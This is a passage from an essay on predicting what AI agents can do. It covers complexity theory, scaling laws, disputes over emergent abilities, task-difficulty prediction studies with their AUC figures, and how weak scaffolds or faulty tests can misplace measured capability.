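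Some true statements may have no short proof. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that if NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, no proof system can give a proof of manageable length for every and-or-not formula that is true whatever values its variables take. In that case, an agent could be searching for a proof too long for any computer to store.

pron used P and NP to answer the commenter simonw, who considered good ways of running and testing code the key to useful coding agents. In the thread that evakhoury posted, pron pointed out that every problem in NP is easy to check, so easy checking can't be what makes the ones in P easy to solve. Similarly, if an agent is already good at a kind of programming task, tests are not the decisive factor. He wanted to know what makes tasks hard for agents in the first place.

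This is a good objection to relying on checkability alone. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and being easy to check doesn't show that a task is one of them. But complexity theory has no counterpart to training. A language model can improve from having its attempts rejected by a checker, while an algorithm for rotas doesn't.

Knowing a problem's complexity class would not settle pron's question either. The solver behind Dafny often succeeds on the formulas that programmers produce, even though the problems it is built to solve are at least as hard as the rota in the worst case. Similarly, an AI could verify most useful programs without an efficient method for all of them.

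The comparison also has a deeper weakness, which is that AI is not a fixed machine that a theorem could describe. Complexity theory assumes a fixed model of computation, so its results last. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs roughly n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and this was as true in 1965 as it is now. AI systems keep changing. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both language models, but the second has a far longer time horizon, after developers changed the data, the training and the scaffold.

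Theorists can study the limits of a particular design. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under a common assumption, a transformer (the network behind language models) can't solve certain problems in a single pass that ordinary programs solve quickly. They also showed that letting it write out intermediate steps removes much of this limit. Current agents write out such steps and can also run ordinary programs, so we can infer little about their abilities from the single-pass limit.

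Measurements can support predictions without a theory, so pron goes too far in thinking that predictions about AI without one rest on arbitrary guesses. A programmer in 1960 could time a sorting routine on lists of 100, 200 and 400 items, see the time roughly quadruple at each step, and predict the result for 800. Pressler recommends a similar approach to software in a 2016 essay, calling on researchers to study real programs and bugs as physicists study nature. He cites a study in which researchers found, without a general theory of correctness, that 92% of catastrophic failures in large distributed systems came from mishandling errors that the software had already reported. They also found that a simple tool that looked for bad error handling would have prevented a third of the failures in four of the systems.

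### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

AI researchers have found one very regular pattern of this kind. During its main training, a language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the average loss with the formula

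`L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28`

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and E, A and B are constants. Doubling N shrinks the second term by 21%. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. In a long specification, the clause about ties may be a few dozen tokens out of thousands, so whether a model learns to include it has almost no effect on the average. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict. The formula also doesn't cover later training with proof checkers or improvements to scaffolds, which account for much of the recent progress.

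In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Small models scored no better than chance, and beyond a certain size the scores rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. In one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the supposed jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

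A specification with 20 clauses illustrates the effect, if we assume that the model's errors are independent:

| Chance of getting one clause right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who scores only complete specifications sees almost no success and then a rapid rise, which they could have predicted from the steady progress on individual clauses. The clinic needs the complete specification, so the change is still sudden for its staff. Schaeffer and his colleagues didn't claim that every sudden ability is an illusion. Their advice is hard to apply to a task such as choosing what to build, which has no list of correct parts to count.

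### Predicting success from the task itself

A newer approach compares what a task demands with what a model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's minds. A language model rated 16,108 benchmark questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The team then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

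If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the model to fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. In practice, the team trained a small statistical program for each model to predict success from the ratings. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a question the model got right a higher predicted chance of success than one the model got wrong. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on kinds of task left out of the training data, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely.

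These results are for questions that a model answers without acting on anything. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied coding agents and gave the model and the scaffold separate scores:

`log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty`

Researchers estimated the difficulty of a new task from its description, code, tests and reference solution. The AUC for new tasks was 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, but 0.70 and 0.74 on two unseen benchmarks. Predictions were less accurate when based only on the task description. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI can build something new has no reference solution to use.

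AUC can also make a predictor look better than it is, as Krsteski and Meyer (2026) show in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. They collected results for 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. A predictor that treated all tasks as equally difficult still had an AUC of 0.715, simply because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. They therefore measured how well their own method ranked tasks by difficulty within a benchmark:

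| Work | What it predicts | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether a language model answers a question correctly | AUC 0.84 | AUC 0.75 |
| Ge and colleagues | Whether a coding agent completes a task | AUC 0.76 to 0.84 | AUC 0.70 and 0.74 |
| Krsteski and Meyer | Which tasks agents find harder | Rank correlation 0.40 | Rank correlation 0.23 |

On unseen benchmarks, the best of the four statistical methods that Krsteski and Meyer compared put two tasks in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That accuracy is somewhat useful to a person designing a benchmark, but far too low for the clinic to judge whether it can trust an agent with its access rule.

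New models are also difficult to predict. Zhou and colleagues have to run each one on their questions first, and the method that Ge and colleagues use can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that isn't in its data, though it predicts new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds well, with an AUC of about 0.93. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes a way to assess a new model without running it as an agent. The model processes 500 recorded runs by other agents, and a program compares its scores for the steps in those runs with the scores of 99 models whose success rates are already known. For 100 open models in a simulated household, the predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size. The typical error was nine percentage points.

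Even this method requires a finished model. To forecast what the models of 2028 will do, someone would first have to extrapolate their abilities from uncertain trends, and errors in rating the tasks would add to that uncertainty.

The ratings also have the least data on the point where Kleppmann and pron disagree. Most of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed did not require understanding other people's minds, and only about 300 questions tested it. None of this research appears to have measured whether an agent can find out something a client forgot to mention. A good theory of how AI does on benchmark questions could therefore exist for years before anyone could use it to predict how well AI gathers requirements.

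### Abilities that tests miss

Every kind of forecast starts from a measurement of what AI can do now, and that measurement may be wrong. A system that passes a test can do the task under those conditions, but one that fails might pass with different prompts, different tools or more time. In Shu and colleagues' tests, for example, the same model passed more than twice as many tasks when the prompt included an expert's strategy.

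Suppose that a better scaffold adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success in the formula from Ge and colleagues. An agent's success rate would rise from 20% to 53% on one task, but only from 95% to 99% on another. Success rates change most on tasks near the boundary, which matter most to a forecaster. Ge and colleagues warn that the formula's simple sum may stop working if developers increasingly train models together with particular scaffolds.

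Faulty tests can also misplace the measured boundary. Bisharat and colleagues' zeros for TLA+ came largely from broken test environments. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such faults by comparing a task's actual difficulty with its predicted difficulty. They tried this on two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had examined. One omitted information that agents needed and was much harder than predicted, with a 9% success rate. The other, which models had probably seen in training, was easier than predicted, with a 72% success rate. Two known examples can't show how often the method would find unknown faults, but they do show that a measured boundary can be wrong in either direction.

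Testers are less likely to wrongly conclude that a model can't do something if they first try several scaffolds and let specialists improve the prompts. To show whether people can do without experts, they should also report the result without that help. A receptionist working alone can't use an ability that appears only when a specialist writes the prompt. But if the specialist builds the prompt into a tool that anyone can download, the receptionist may have the ability the next day, with no new model and no change in the trend that forecasters were watching.
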